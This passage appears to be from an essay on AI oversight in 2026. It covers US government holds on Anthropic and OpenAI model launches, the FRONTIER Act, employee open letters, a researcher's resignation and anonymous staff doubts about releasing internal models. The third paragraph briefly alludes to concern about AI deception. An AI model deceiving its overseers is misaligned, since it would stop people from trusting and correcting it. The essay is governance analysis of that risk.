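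The US government has already stopped models from being offered without any of these measures. On 10 June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing in an essay covered in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Mythos, until 1 July.

By late June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, officials had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a few partners first. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan (2026) writes in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow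 its next model’s release* that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

These interventions changed launches within days, which no AI employee is known to have done. But no public account links either one to an objection from the companies' staff. Officials acted on their own worries about national security and hacking, so a researcher worried about deception could not have invoked the same power. Riley also found it unclear what the vetting involved. A nuclear plant's owner can contest an NRC shutdown order through a set legal procedure. By contrast, LawAI, a legal research institute, criticizes the government for using powers not designed for AI without giving the company due process.

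Congress is considering a bill that would give outside review a clearer legal basis. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, says the FRONTIER Act would provide for independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency power, and would override some state laws. Developers would find it harder to restrict auditors with a legal mandate than reviewers who depend on their permission.

### Letters, resignations and anonymous doubts

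On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The 2024 letter had 13 signers and asked companies to let staff speak.

The letter's premise has drawn some criticism. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan accept that AI is moving quickly toward automating its own research, but they think it less clear how much this would speed up progress in what AI can do.

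In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Within days, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman promised embedded evaluators. President Trump called the talk of a slowdown a "hoax", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

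The timing suggests that the staff's warnings helped, but Amodei gave other reasons, beginning with how fast AI had advanced since the summer. He may have started the essay before Coxon resigned. The clearest results so far are company commitments, and OpenAI has already delivered less than Altman promised.

On 24 November, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described debates in which some people wanted to keep future models for internal use and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

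Mills cites many sources, but they are anonymous, and the report doesn't link their doubts to a dated objection to a particular launch. The report can't have caused the training delay that Amodei described six days later, because Anthropic's spokesperson had already cited delays to pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, when answering Axios. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect its next model from theft and improve its alignment. OpenAI has announced a similar delay. The internal debates may well have influenced both decisions, but neither company has said so.

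Because rival developers compete to hire them, AI staff have a source of power that nuclear workers mostly lack. Amodei writes that companies become much more interested in a safety practice when recruits turn them down for Anthropic and tell them that practice was the reason. OpenAI employees used this power in their 2023 revolt to demand their chief executive's return, but no comparable number of staff has yet threatened to resign over the release of a model.
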